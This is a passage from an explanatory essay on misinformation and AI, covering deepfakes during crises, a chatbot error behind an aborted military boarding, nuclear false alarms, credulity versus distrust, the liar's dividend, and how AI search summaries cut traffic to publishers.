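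Israel's defence ministry called the story entirely false the next day, also on Twitter. The two countries have no diplomatic relations, so neither ministry could contact the other through an embassy. In The Times of Israel's *Pakistani officials chide defense minister for Israel nuclear threat*, the retired Pakistani diplomat Ali Sarwar Naqvi faulted Asif for not verifying the source or consulting the foreign ministry. Asif deleted the tweet and nothing more came of it. Analysts at NTI, an American nuclear-risk organisation, worried about a repeat during a real diplomatic crisis.

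In May 2025, while India and Pakistan were fighting, a deepfake (a realistic AI forgery) appeared to show a Pakistani general admitting the loss of two fighter jets. Its makers combined footage of a real news conference on 8 May with an AI-generated voice. Alt News documented that news outlets published reports based on the video and later deleted them. The Indian fact-checkers at Boom had exposed it by 1:15 p.m. on 9 May in *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake* (Chatterjee, 2025).

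False claims circulated on both sides. DW found that a video falsely presented as Indian missiles hitting Pakistan had 5 million views. Global Voices (2025) describes invented reports of Pakistani strikes on Indian bases, and an Indian account that urged followers to spread any news that damaged Pakistan, "true or false". However, there is no public sign that either military acted on these videos. Pakistan's commanders knew how many jets they had lost, and India had its own radar and pilots. On 10 May, senior officers from the two armies agreed on a ceasefire by telephone.

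In March 2026, President Trump described seeing a video of the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln on fire. *Trump fooled by fake AI video* (Stone, 2026) reports that he called his generals, who told him it was fake. PolitiFact (2026) had rated such footage false two weeks before he told the story, and other fact-checkers had traced one clip to a video game, but it isn't clear when he made the call. The commander-in-chief seems to have taken the video seriously enough to ask about it, though one phone call settled the question.

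### A cargo ship near Iran

The most serious known case of 2026 involved a mistake rather than a forgery. CNN reported on 18 September that the American military had sent armed troops by air to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that it was secretly carrying parts for nuclear weapons. An analyst in the special operations forces had used a language model that wrongly identified the cargo, apparently by combining intercepted communications with material from the internet. According to Toyo Keizai's *米中AI覇権競争には軍事衝突のリスクが潜んでいた*, officials looking for further confirmation discovered the error minutes before the operation was due to begin.

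Lebanon24's *هل يحتاج العالم إلى معاهدة لحماية الحقيقة من الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* adds that the analyst worked for the Pacific special operations command and had asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot's mistake went into an intelligence report that helped justify the operation. The article dates the incident to September, while Toyo Keizai dates it to the spring. September may be when the public learned of it.

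One person familiar with the events told CNN that the mistake could have started a war with China. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that the technology world is neglecting a real danger because it is preoccupied with imaginary doomsdays. China might only have protested if its merchant ship had been boarded, and the public account relies heavily on CNN's sources, but the chain of events is plausible. Tucker (2026), in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, reported that a special operations leader had warned in August that AI-enabled deception makes a large conflict more likely. The ship incident was nearly such a case, although nobody intended to deceive.

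### Decision time and correction time

| False report | What people did | Time to correction | Could they undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House explosions, 2013 | Sold shares within minutes | 5 minutes | Yes, though some sellers lost money |
| Israeli nuclear threat, 2016 | Issued a nuclear warning after three days | 4 days | Yes, by deleting it |
| Pentagon explosion, 2023 | Sold shares | About 20 minutes | Yes, though some sellers may have lost money |
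| Pakistani general's admission, 2025 | Published news reports | About a day | Yes, by deleting them |
| Tanker escort, 2026 | Sold oil | 10 to 25 minutes, until deletion | Partly |
| Burning aircraft carrier, 2026 | Asked a general | One phone call | There was nothing to undo |
| Nuclear parts on a ship, 2026 | Sent troops by air | Minutes before boarding | Yes, by calling off the boarding |

In six of these seven episodes, people acted before the correction. Only Trump appears to have asked first. The special operations officials checked only after the aircraft had taken off. In those six, people escaped serious harm mainly because they could still reverse what they had done, so checking deserves less credit than one might hope.

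A fall in share prices is among the easier effects to reverse, because traders can buy back what they sold. A bank run can be much harder to reverse, because it can make a false rumour true. Suppose a bank owes depositors £100 million and holds £20 million in cash and £85 million in sound loans. It is solvent, because its assets exceed its debts by £5 million. A rumour that it is insolvent then leads depositors to withdraw £60 million within a day. The bank pays out its cash and has to raise the other £40 million quickly. If buyers pay only 80% of what the loans are worth, it must sell £50 million of them. It then has £35 million in loans and still owes depositors £40 million, so it is insolvent.

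In 2019, rumours about the British bank Metro Bank spread on WhatsApp and prompted customers to withdraw money. Tech Policy Press notes that a real fall in the bank's share price made the rumours more credible. The bank was solvent and survived. Deposit insurance and emergency loans from central banks exist partly to stop such runs, since depositors who expect to get their money back have little reason to rush to withdraw it.

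### Could a deepfake start a nuclear war?

Decisions about nuclear warnings, like those in markets, are made quickly. A missile fired from Russia would take about half an hour to reach the United States, which might leave a president ten minutes to decide whether to launch American missiles before it landed. Nobody can recall a missile in flight, so U is zero. An American president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement, so one person's false belief could be enough to cause one.

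Militaries have made errors of this kind without AI. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported American missile launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false, partly because it showed only five missiles and he expected a real attack to involve many more. Dumbacher (2025), in *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, argues that the danger of accidents is as high now as it was during the Cold War, and that deepfakes could add to it. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, worry that existing AI systems could speed up escalation, amplify human blind spots and flood leaders with information when they have least time to read it.

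An obvious objection is that nobody launches missiles because of a video. The United States detects launches with infrared satellites and incoming missiles with radar, and a forged speech on social media would not affect either. Governments also have intelligence services, and some have hotlines to their rivals. On 9 November 1979, someone mistakenly transmitted a recorded attack scenario beyond the headquarters of NORAD, the American and Canadian air-defence command. Air-defence aircraft took off, but according to a diplomatic account cited in Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*, built-in checks exposed the error in under six minutes. The aircraft returned. None had carried nuclear weapons, and no strategic nuclear unit had raised its alert level.

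That reply works well against a deepfake on its own, but less well against one that changes how people interpret a separate false alarm. Genetic Literacy Project (2026) republished a commentary that describes this route, in which synthetic content shapes early assessments in a crisis. Bayes' rule shows how this could matter. Suppose an alarm is 1,000 times as likely during an attack as at other times. If an officer starts with odds of 1 to 100,000 that an attack is under way, the alarm raises them to 1 to 100, and the officer will probably treat it as a fault. If a forged declaration of war has raised the starting odds to 1 to 1,000, the same alarm makes an attack as likely as not.

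However, the forgery and the false alarm would have to coincide. Suppose leaders believe the forgery for six hours and serious false alarms happen once a year, at random. The chance that an alarm falls within those six hours is about 1 in 1,500. The real chance could be higher, because forgers are most likely to act during a crisis, when nervous militaries also take more actions that a rival could mistake for an attack. But a forged speech circulates for hours before it matters, which gives a government time to ask the other government about it.

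A more serious worry is that AI inside the warning process could make the checks less independent. Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical case in which one AI assistant summarises a fictional missile strike from a military exercise, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third uses the briefing to propose an urgent response. If the exercise label is lost along the way, an officer sees three consistent documents that all come from one invented event. Together they amount to a single piece of evidence, as do the votes of Condorcet's voters when they all copy one adviser.

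AI could also help correct false reports faster. Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) notes that American early-warning systems are already partly automated, and that AI could improve how they process and verify information. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to let machines decide on a launch, but that AI makes human miscalculation more likely. The cargo ship incident fits this view, since people decided to send the aircraft.

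### What the crisis workshops found

*Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger 2026) reports the results of workshops that Demos and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) held in September 2025. The workshops were much like the earlier ones at CSER. Thirty people from industry, universities and government developed four crisis scenarios: a financial crash, a chemical attack blamed on a minority through deepfakes, a legal system full of corrupted records, and a foreign power that exploits its control of digital infrastructure.

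In the crash scenario, hostile states first spend a long time weakening confidence in British banks with exaggerated but plausible stories. Investigators then uncover small, real thefts from accounts, which propagandists present as proof of a cover-up. Deepfakes of trusted people in finance spread the panic, and banking apps fail under the rush of withdrawals. When one bank needs emergency help from the Treasury, the public sees this as confirmation that the system is collapsing, so the rescue worsens the run it was meant to end.

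In this scenario, diffuse misbelief makes people more vulnerable to the acute kind. People who already distrust official reassurance will keep withdrawing money after an accurate denial, so correction takes longer even if the authorities respond at once. Tech Policy Press reports that only 43% of Britons consider the government trustworthy.

The riots that followed the Southport stabbings of July 2024 show that false stories can do harm even after an official denial. Stories about the attacker's identity spread while officials released little information. The next day, before any rioting, police said that a widely shared name was wrong, but a riot still broke out that evening and others followed in other towns. Nobody can say how much of the violence the false stories caused, since many rioters were already hostile to migrants and Muslims.

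The experts found no single remedy and recommended work in seven areas, including local news, digital signatures that verify where content came from, and agreed crisis procedures for online platforms. Think Digital Partners (2026) describes a separate CETaS study that urged AI companies to set up channels for sharing information about threats. These ideas are sensible, but the workshops did not test whether any of them would speed up corrections enough to matter. Tech Policy Press also credits earlier workshops with anticipating real events. That claim is hard to assess, because anyone who writes several broad scenarios will probably see something like one of them happen.

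### How far working institutions help

Institutions can protect against a fabricated event in a crisis only if they can check reports of it before people act on them. A retraction that takes twelve years, as *The Lancet*'s did, would be useless here, and even a good fact-checker who needs a day is too slow for a financial market. NORAD's checks worked in 1979 because it had set them up in advance and its staff knew how to use them.

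An institution can also give itself more time. American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% before mid-afternoon, which gives traders a chance to find out what happened. Nuclear states with missile submarines can wait because the submarines could retaliate even after an attack. A false warning is much less dangerous when a leader plans to wait for confirmed explosions than when the leader plans to launch before the missiles land and has ten minutes to decide.

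The record is encouraging but short. Even if the seven episodes in the table were a fair sample, the absence of disaster in all seven would rule out only a failure rate above about 35%, at the usual 95% confidence level. They are not a fair sample, because governments keep many near-misses secret and most of these episodes never came close to disaster. Eurasia Review suggests inserting faults into military exercises to see whether staff catch them. Measuring how long staff take would show whether a check that works in principle is fast enough for the minutes a commander would have.

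## Believing too much and believing too little

A run on a sound bank can continue because depositors are too credulous and believe a false rumour about it, or because they are too suspicious and reject an accurate denial. *Generalized distrust* is doubt applied equally to all sources, including reliable ones.

People can easily avoid either of these mistakes by always making the other. Someone who believes nothing, for example, is never fooled but misses every true warning. *Discernment* is the ability to tell true claims from false ones, as distinct from a general readiness to believe or doubt. A campaign against misinformation can lower belief in false claims by improving people's discernment, or merely by making them doubt everything a little more.

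### Two publics and a hundred news items

Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s for tasks such as spotting aircraft on radar, measures discernment and suspicion separately. It assumes that true claims seem more plausible than false ones on average, though the two overlap a lot, and that a person accepts every claim above some threshold of plausibility.

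Let H be the share of true items that people accept and F the share of false items that they accept. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2.

Discernment is d′, and it is zero for people who can't tell true from false at all. The threshold is c, which is negative for people who lean towards belief and positive for people who lean towards doubt. (In the earlier model of false belief, c stood for the rate of correction, which is unrelated.)

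Suppose two publics each read 100 news items, of which 95 are true and 5 are false.

| | Trusting public | Suspicious public |
|---|---|---|
| True items accepted (H) | 90% | 75% |
| False items accepted (F) | 40% | 20% |
| Discernment (d′) | 1.53 | 1.52 |
| Threshold (c) | −0.51 | +0.08 |
| True items rejected | 9.5 | 23.75 |
| False items accepted | 2 | 1 |
| Total errors | 11.5 | 24.75 |

The suspicious public believes half as many falsehoods as the trusting public, but it rejects 14 more true items, so it makes more than twice as many errors overall. It is no better at judging claims. At these rates, suspicion reduces errors only if more than 43% of the items are false. Even if 25% were false, the share Science Feedback found for disputed topics on TikTok, the trusting public would make fewer errors.

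Counting errors this way makes credulity look better than it is. Someone who accepted all 100 items would make only five errors, but few people would recommend accepting everything. Believing in a fake cancer cure can do far more harm than ignoring a true story about a local election. In this example, the suspicious public does better if believing a falsehood is more than about 14 times as harmful as missing a truth. That may well be true of some medical claims, but probably not of most news.

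### Calling a real scandal fake

When the public is suspicious, guilty people can benefit by calling authentic evidence fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the *liar's dividend*. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, explains that once people know how realistic deepfakes have become, they are more likely to believe someone who falsely calls a real recording a deepfake.

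*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested this in five experiments with 15,287 American adults. Participants read about a real scandal in which a politician had said something insensitive or embarrassing, though in two of the experiments they sometimes watched it instead. The scandals involved two Democrats and two Republicans, none of them in office or running for it, and the researchers invented the politicians' responses. Some participants saw no response, while others saw the politician call the story fake, either by stressing how hard it is to know what is true these days or by blaming political opponents.

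Falsely claiming that a text report was fake increased support for the politician, by 0.17 standard deviations when the claim appealed to uncertainty and by 0.21 when it attacked opponents. In the first experiment, 44% of participants opposed a politician who stayed silent, compared with 32% to 34% for one who falsely claimed the report was fake. Even people who favoured the other party became less hostile to the politician.

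The tactic mostly failed against video, with no clear gain in support in three of the four tests. In the other test, in November 2022, attacking opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. Partisan feeling just after the midterm elections or growing awareness of deepfakes may explain this. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8% between the two video experiments. The comparison between text and video is also a little unfair, because the politician only had to deny the text report but had to allege that somebody had deepfaked the video, which is a stranger claim.

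It is less clear that the politicians gained because people stopped believing the story. In the last experiment, 44% of participants who saw no response believed that the politician had made the remark, and a claim that the story was fake lowered this to about 35%. Earlier experiments, which used a vaguer question, found no clear change in belief.

The gain may also have little to do with modern fakes. Schiff and colleagues compared the appeal to uncertainty with an apology and with a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation. The appeal won 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology, but its lead of 0.06 over the plain denial could have been due to chance. Liars may always have gained about this much support from denials. Or plain denials may also work better now that people expect fakes, but this experiment could not test that.

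A single false claim of fakery did not reduce trust in the media compared with silence, but at most a third of those who saw no response trusted the media to begin with. Another experiment by the same researchers found that a fact-check can remove what the politician gains from such a claim. Litigants have also tried to dismiss recordings in court as fake.

People can also sincerely doubt authentic footage. In January 2019, soldiers in Gabon attempted a coup about a week after President Ali Bongo, who had been seriously ill, appeared in a video that some people took for a deepfake. According to MIT Technology Review, the soldiers cited the video as part of their motivation, and later forensic analysis found no sign of manipulation. But Bongo had been largely out of public view for two months, so people had reasons to distrust the government even if they had never heard of deepfakes.

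### Deception or uncertainty

Deepfakes may also make people unsure without deceiving them. In an experiment published in 2020, Vaccari and Chadwick used a well-known fake in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. The comedian Jordan Peele voiced Obama, and the full video reveals that it is fake. The researchers showed 2,005 British adults either the full video or one of two short clips without the reveal, then asked whether Obama had ever used that insult against Trump.

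| Version | Said yes | Said they didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| 4-second clip | 14.9% | 35.1% |
| 26-second clip | 16.4% | 36.9% |
| Full video with the reveal | 16.9% | 27.5% |

People who saw the deceptive clips were no more likely to believe that Obama had said it, but were more likely to be unsure. Those who were unsure also reported less trust in news on social media. Vaccari and Chadwick worry about a spiral in which uncertainty leads to distrust, distrust leads to cynicism, and cynical people take less care over what they share.

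Their experiment provides only weak evidence for the first steps and none for the later ones. Multiplying the rise in uncertainty by the gap in trust between unsure and other participants gives a fall in trust of about 0.015 points on a question with four possible answers. The researchers also didn't assign people to be unsure, so something else about the unsure participants could explain their lower trust. The fake was unusually hard to believe because Obama was known for his composure, and a subtler falsehood might have deceived more people.

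### Tests with current synthetic video

Video generators have improved a great deal since then. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested 973 Americans in November 2025 with clips from three recent generators, OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 and Midjourney. Each person watched 18 silent videos of everyday scenes, such as people cooking. Half were AI-generated, and participants judged whether each one was. They were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and their average discernment was 0.66.

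Viewers leaned very slightly towards calling videos real, though this could be due to chance. These averages imply that a typical viewer accepted about 38% of the AI videos as real and rejected about 36% of the real ones.

People can lean strongly in opposite directions and still average out near zero. With average discernment, someone one standard deviation more suspicious than average would reject about half of the real videos, while someone one standard deviation more credulous would accept about half of the AI ones. Some of this spread must be noise, because each person judged only 18 videos.

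Before starting, participants predicted on average that they would get 62% right, which was roughly how well they did, but they overestimated their rank among other participants by about 13 percentile points. People who were overconfident in their individual judgments were also more inclined to call videos real and more willing to share them.

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, ran a smaller test in which 87 people judged 36 clips. Their accuracy depended heavily on how designers had made the AI clips:

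| Type of clip | Judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Real footage | 64% |
| AI animation of a still image | 79% |
| Real footage that AI extended beyond its frame | 49% |
| AI video made from a text description | 43% |

Viewers therefore accepted 57% of the clips made from text as real, compared with 64% of the real clips, which gives a discernment of only about 0.18. They also judged about half of the real nature scenes to be AI-generated. Sarfraz and colleagues conclude that people tend to assume videos are synthetic, but their averages suggest a slight tendency to assume videos are real, since only about 46% of all answers were "AI" when half of the clips were AI-generated.

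People in both tests were asked to look for AI. Someone scrolling through cooking videos hasn't been, and probably accepts more fakes. Viewers in both tests also had to judge the pictures without sound and without knowing who had posted them, which is often the best clue.

AI seems to have made people less able to tell real videos from fake ones, without clearly making them more trusting or more doubtful. Conversations with chatbots seem more likely to make people too credulous than too doubtful. In the persuasion experiments, listeners barely noticed inaccurate claims, and people trusted AI more after it had misled them about a conspiracy theory. Falling trust in the news is weak evidence that AI causes distrust, because trust began falling in many countries long before generative AI.

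Lower discernment can still cause distrust indirectly, through how people respond to it. Suppose the trusting public's discernment fell from 1.53 to the 0.66 that Xue and colleagues measured. If people went on accepting 90% of true items, they would now accept 73% of false ones and make about 13 errors per 100 items, up from 11.5. If they instead made sure they still accepted no more than 40% of false items, they would have to reject a third of true ones and would make about 34 errors. Most of that increase would come from their effort to avoid being fooled. This example exaggerates, since news usually comes with a source that helps people judge it.

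The same loss of discernment could raise the liar's dividend. In most of the tests by Schiff and colleagues, politicians did not benefit from calling a scandal fake when it was on video, presumably because people thought video was hard to fake. Those experiments ended in November 2022, before Veo 3 and Sora 2 existed. People who now reject a third of real cooking videos may be more willing to believe a politician who says a real video of a scandal is fake, though they often have more reason to trust a recording from a known news outlet.

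### Remedies that also lower belief in true claims

Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. They wrote two versions of each, one like existing practice and one that they hoped would do less harm. Participants saw two Facebook posts with one of these messages, or were in a control group, and then rated the accuracy of several true and false claims. The American results were:

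| Message | Effect on ratings of false claims | Effect on ratings of true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-check that focuses on who made the claim | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| Fact-check that focuses on the claim | −0.37 | No clear change |
| Tips for spotting fake news | −0.14 | No clear change |
| Tips for spotting bias | No clear change | −0.10 |
| Coverage of misinformation | −0.14 | −0.13 |
| The same, adding that misinformation is rare | −0.27 | −0.13 |

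In the United States, only the two kinds of fact-check clearly improved discernment. In Poland, none of the messages improved it, and the ordinary coverage of misinformation made it worse. Focusing on the claim did not seem to weaken true beliefs in the United States, but in Poland it lowered ratings of true claims by 0.16. The effects in Hong Kong were too small to distinguish from zero.

Even a message that improves discernment can do net harm if true items are far more common than false ones. With 95 true items and 5 false ones, the first fact-check in the table would lower belief in false items by 0.35 × 5, or about 1.8 in total, and belief in true items by 0.11 × 95, or about 10. This assumes that the fact-check affects everything people read as much as it affected the claims in the survey, which seems unlikely. The American effects, including the helpful ones, had also disappeared a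 week later. This suggests that constant warnings about fakes could be worse than occasional corrections of particular claims, though it is not a case against fact-checking.

### Raising trust in reliable sources

Vaccari and Chadwick suggested that policymakers try to increase trust in good information as well as limit deepfakes. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, used a simple model to ask how much each approach could achieve. They assumed that 5% of the news people see comes from unreliable sources, and that people accept 60% of reliable news and 30% of misinformation. Their information score adds up the reliable items people accept, subtracts the false ones they accept, and divides by the total:

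100 × (0.95 × 0.60 − 0.05 × 0.30) = 55.5.

If nobody believed any misinformation, the score would rise by only 1.5 points, to 57. Raising acceptance of reliable news by one percentage point adds 0.95 points. Acerbi and colleagues report that this one-point increase does as much as eliminating belief in misinformation. By their formula, the increase would have to be about 1.6 points, which is still small. If 25% of items were false, it would have to be ten points.

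Another version of the analysis considered that misinformation might make people distrust reliable news. Even when accepting a false item reduced later acceptance of reliable news 100 times as strongly as accepting a reliable item reduced later acceptance of misinformation, people remained more likely to accept reliable news than misinformation. The score fell by about 20 points, mostly because people rejected more reliable news. A small rise in acceptance of reliable news still did more good than eliminating belief in misinformation.

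The acceptance rates come from experiments in which people rejected about 40% of true headlines. At those rates, people would make 39.5 errors per 100 items, and 38 of those errors would be rejecting something true. People probably make fewer errors in everyday life, because researchers often choose headlines that are neither too easy nor too hard to judge.

The score also rewards credulity, since someone who believed everything would get 90. And it treats every item as equally important. Acerbi and colleagues reply that a reliable item can counter each damaging falsehood, so accepting the reliable item is worth as much as avoiding the falsehood. That reply fails when the reliable item arrives too late, as it can in a financial or military crisis.

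Another problem is that the model classifies news by its source. It would count the *Chicago Tribune* headline about the doctor who died after his vaccination as reliable information, and increasing trust in newspapers would presumably have led more people to draw the wrong conclusion from it. Still, the model is a convincing argument that a campaign against rare falsehoods has to be very careful not to weaken people's belief in everything else.

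### Corrections that nobody believes

Generalized distrust can make people reject corrections, which are true items, but it also makes them reject falsehoods, so it doesn't necessarily increase false belief. Suppose the trusting public has the starting rates of the earlier model, 2% a month for taking up a falsehood and 18% for giving it up, which leave 10% of people believing it. The suspicious public accepts half as many false items and five-sixths as many true ones, so its rates would be 1% and 15%, and false belief would settle at about 6%. In a survey of false beliefs, this public would look better off.

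But it would be harder to convince that public of anything new. If a health agency warned 100,000 people that their water was contaminated, 25,000 would ignore the warning, compared with 10,000 in the trusting public. Fewer people would believe a false warning too, which helps if false warnings are common.

People also rarely distrust all sources equally. If they doubt only the people who issue corrections, they keep accepting falsehoods at the same rate. Halving only the correction rate would raise false belief to 18%, as in the earlier model. A propagandist therefore has more to gain by discrediting journalists and health agencies than by making people suspicious in general.

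If the health agency has often been wrong, a campaign to raise trust in it would make people easier to mislead. Publishing the water tests so that an independent laboratory could check them would help people tell a sound warning from a false one, whether they tend to believe too much or too little.

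## AI search answers and the money that pays for reporting

Somebody has to pay for the reporting that lets people check claims. Suppose a local newspaper obtains water tests and reports that a town's supply is contaminated. A resident asks Google whether the water is safe, and an AI-generated summary above the search results gives her the right answer, with a link to the newspaper. She stops drinking the water but never opens the article. The newspaper's reporting has given her a true belief, but the newspaper has earned no advertising money from her.

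If enough readers do the same, the newspaper may no longer be able to afford the reporter. That would damage an institution without anyone having stated or believed anything false. Fixing the errors in AI answers wouldn't help the newspaper, because readers who could fully trust the summary would have even less reason to open the article.

An *AI answer engine* is a search tool or chatbot that composes an answer from sources, so users don't have to visit them. Google began showing AI Overviews, its AI-written summaries, to all American users in May 2024. They have more than 2.5 billion monthly users by Google's count, according to Thubron's *Google ordered to let publishers in UK opt out*. These summaries harm reporting only if they reduce visits to publishers' sites, the lost visits reduce publishers' income, and publishers respond by doing less reporting. There is good evidence that they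 reduce visits, but weaker evidence for the two later steps.

### Hiding the summaries

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran a field experiment with 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer. Participants installed an extension that recorded their browsing for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 of them. For another 374, it removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search tool.

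Google produced a summary for about 42% of searches. Hiding it had a large effect:

| | Summaries shown | Summaries hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites, per search with a summary | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with a summary that led to no such click | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks to outside websites, per search without a summary | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The summaries therefore reduced clicks by about 38% when they appeared. When Google produced no summary, people with and without the extension clicked about equally often, as expected if the extension only hid summaries. Both groups also made about as many searches and clicked on about as many advertisements. In a revised version of the paper, which PPC Land dates to 17 June 2026, the fall in clicks is 39.8%.

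Almost all of the effect came from summaries at the top of the page, where more than 80% of them appeared. In those searches, people made an average of 0.32 clicks with the summary and 0.60 without it. Summaries lower on the page made no difference to clicks, though Google may put them there for different kinds of questions.

Google has argued that people who click after reading a summary are more valuable visitors. Agarwal and Sen report in ProMarket that they found no difference in how long visitors stayed or how often they left immediately. Links inside the summaries produced only about 8% of all clicks.

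Removing the summaries didn't make people less satisfied either. With or without them, participants rated their satisfaction, the quality of information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5. More than 95% noticed no change to Google or weren't sure. Agarwal and Sen conclude that the summaries take visits from publishers without measurably improving search. This is a fair reading, but a five-point rating given after two weeks could easily fail to show a saving of a few seconds per search.

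Many of the people assigned to AI Mode uninstalled the extension or found ways around it, so those who remained are not a fair sample. They made 0.36 clicks to outside sites per search, compared with 0.52 for people using Google as usual, and rated their experience at about 3 out of 5.

The experiment did not cover phones, and it counted visits to outside websites of every kind, most of which do no reporting.

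### From one search to a whole website

A fall of 38% on some searches is a much smaller fall in a publisher's total traffic. If all searches would otherwise draw about the same number of clicks, the loss across all searches is

0.42 × 0.38 ≈ 0.16,

or 16%. A site that gets 30% of its visits from search would lose 30% of that, or about 5% of all its visits.

As a rough check, across all searches in the experiment, people made 0.52 clicks per search with summaries and 0.64 without them, or 19% fewer with summaries. Part of this gap came from searches where the extension had hidden nothing, so that part was probably due to chance. The estimated loss is about 13% if we use each person's total clicks over the two weeks and count only the loss on affected searches.

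The loss also depends on what people search for. Xu and colleagues found AI Overviews on 64.7% of searches phrased as questions, but on only 13.7% of trending searches and even fewer searches on politically sensitive topics. At the 13.7% rate, search clicks would fall by about 5%, and a site that gets 30% of its visits from search would lose less than 2% of its total visits. At the 64.7% rate, search clicks would fall by about a quarter. A newspaper covering the day's news is probably closer to the lower figure, and a site that explains how to remove a wine stain is closer to the higher one.

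Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared monthly visits from search engines to about half a million English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in German, and did the same for French. Google made AI Overviews standard in the United States in May 2024 but not in most German- and French-speaking countries until 2025. After the American launch, search traffic to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to the French ones, or about 100 million fewer visits a month.

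That looks hard to reconcile with a fall of 38%, but the experiment measured searches that produced a summary, while the Wikipedia study measured all search visits from everywhere. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and Google handles about 90% of searches. If 42% of those searches produced a summary and each summary removed 38% of clicks, total search traffic would fall by

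0.40 × 0.90 × 0.42 × 0.38 ≈ 0.06.

The close match is partly luck, because nobody recorded how often in 2024 summaries appeared on searches that would have led to Wikipedia. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also suggest that Wikipedia may lose less than ordinary publishers, and that people who volunteer for a browser experiment may be unusually active users.

Their estimate is less secure than the experiment's because Google did not choose countries at random, so something else may have changed English traffic in 2024. In the comparison with German articles, their conclusion holds as long as such unrelated changes were no more than about 40% as large as the biggest one before the launch. The limit is 35% for French, so the margin isn't wide in either case. A comparison with Japanese articles gives a fall of 16.5%, but it covers a shorter period and a very different readership. An earlier version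 of the study put the fall at about 15%, and Xu and colleagues still cite that figure.

### What publishers report

Publishers report much larger losses. Chartbeat, a company that measures traffic for publishers, found that search engines supplied 12% of page views at its North American clients in the third quarter of 2026, down from 21% a year earlier. If total page views were unchanged, page views from search fell by about 43%.

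Chartbeat describes overall traffic as steady, but Search Engine Journal's *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers* notes that Chartbeat gives no totals and doesn't say whether it measured the same sites in both years. The search share fell in nine of ten regions and rose in Africa. According to ECO's *Tráfego de pesquisa nos publishers do Sul da Europa volta a recuar* (2026), Chartbeat takes the steady total as a sign that audiences still rely on their preferred outlets but reach them in other ways. If so, many publishers have replaced the lost visits.

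Some large companies have not. People Inc., which owns *People* and Allrecipes, has lost 70% of its visits from Google in two years, according to AdExchanger's *With Search Traffic Down 70%, People Inc. Bets On Revenue*. Its chief executive, Neil Vogel, said AI Overviews now appear at the top of 90% of searches related to its content. In the experiment, a summary in that position reduced clicks by 47%, so summaries on 90% of searches would remove about 42% of search visits. This leaves much of the 70% loss unexplained.

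Changes to Google's rankings are another possible cause. Digiday's *Media Briefing* lists an estimated 25% fall in Reddit's visits from Google after a ranking update in November 2026. Chatbots may also be a cause. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, found from American households' browsing records that people visited an outside website from 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. The gap partly reflects what people use ChatGPT for, since someone who wants help with a cover letter has no website to visit. But websites that depend on advertising also got a smaller share of ChatGPT's referrals than of Google's.

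Households that started using ChatGPT searched more at first, then about 39% less after about five months. They chose when to start, so other changes in their lives may explain some of this. In February 2025, OpenAI gave web search to people using ChatGPT without an account. Shi and colleagues found no clear overall change in conventional searching after that, although households that had searched relatively little cut back by about a third.

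Revenue has fallen much less than traffic. People Inc.'s website sessions fell by 26% in the third quarter of 2026, but revenue tied to those sessions fell by only 6%, and its total digital revenue rose by 2%. At Ziff Davis, which owns the technology site CNET, visits from Google fell by about 37% (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*), but technology and shopping revenue fell by 3.8% (TheWrap, *AI Shopping Is Booming. For Publishers, Is This an Opportunity or Reckoning?*).

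The British publisher Future has done worse than People Inc. American search visits to its site Tom's Guide fell by 64% in the year to October, according to figures from the analytics company Similarweb cited by TheWrap. Future's commissions on products bought through its links had already fallen by 24% in the first half of its financial year. People Inc.'s commissions grew by 4%.

### The clicks that Google now counts

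Until December 2026, publishers could see how often their pages appeared in Google's AI features but not how many people clicked. Google released the click figures worldwide just before a 3 December deadline set by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Google says its AI features send billions of clicks to websites every week, and that half of the sites appearing in them daily get a higher click-through rate (the share of appearances that lead to a click) there than from search overall.

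Independent checks have been less favourable. IBTimes Australia's *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) reports a test of ten sites with an average click-through rate of 2.7% in AI features and 7.1% in ordinary search. The consultant Lily Ray found rates of 13% to 21% on login pages, free tools and giveaways, but close to zero on definitions and lists of the best products. This makes sense because people can read a definition in the summary, but they still have to visit the site to log in.

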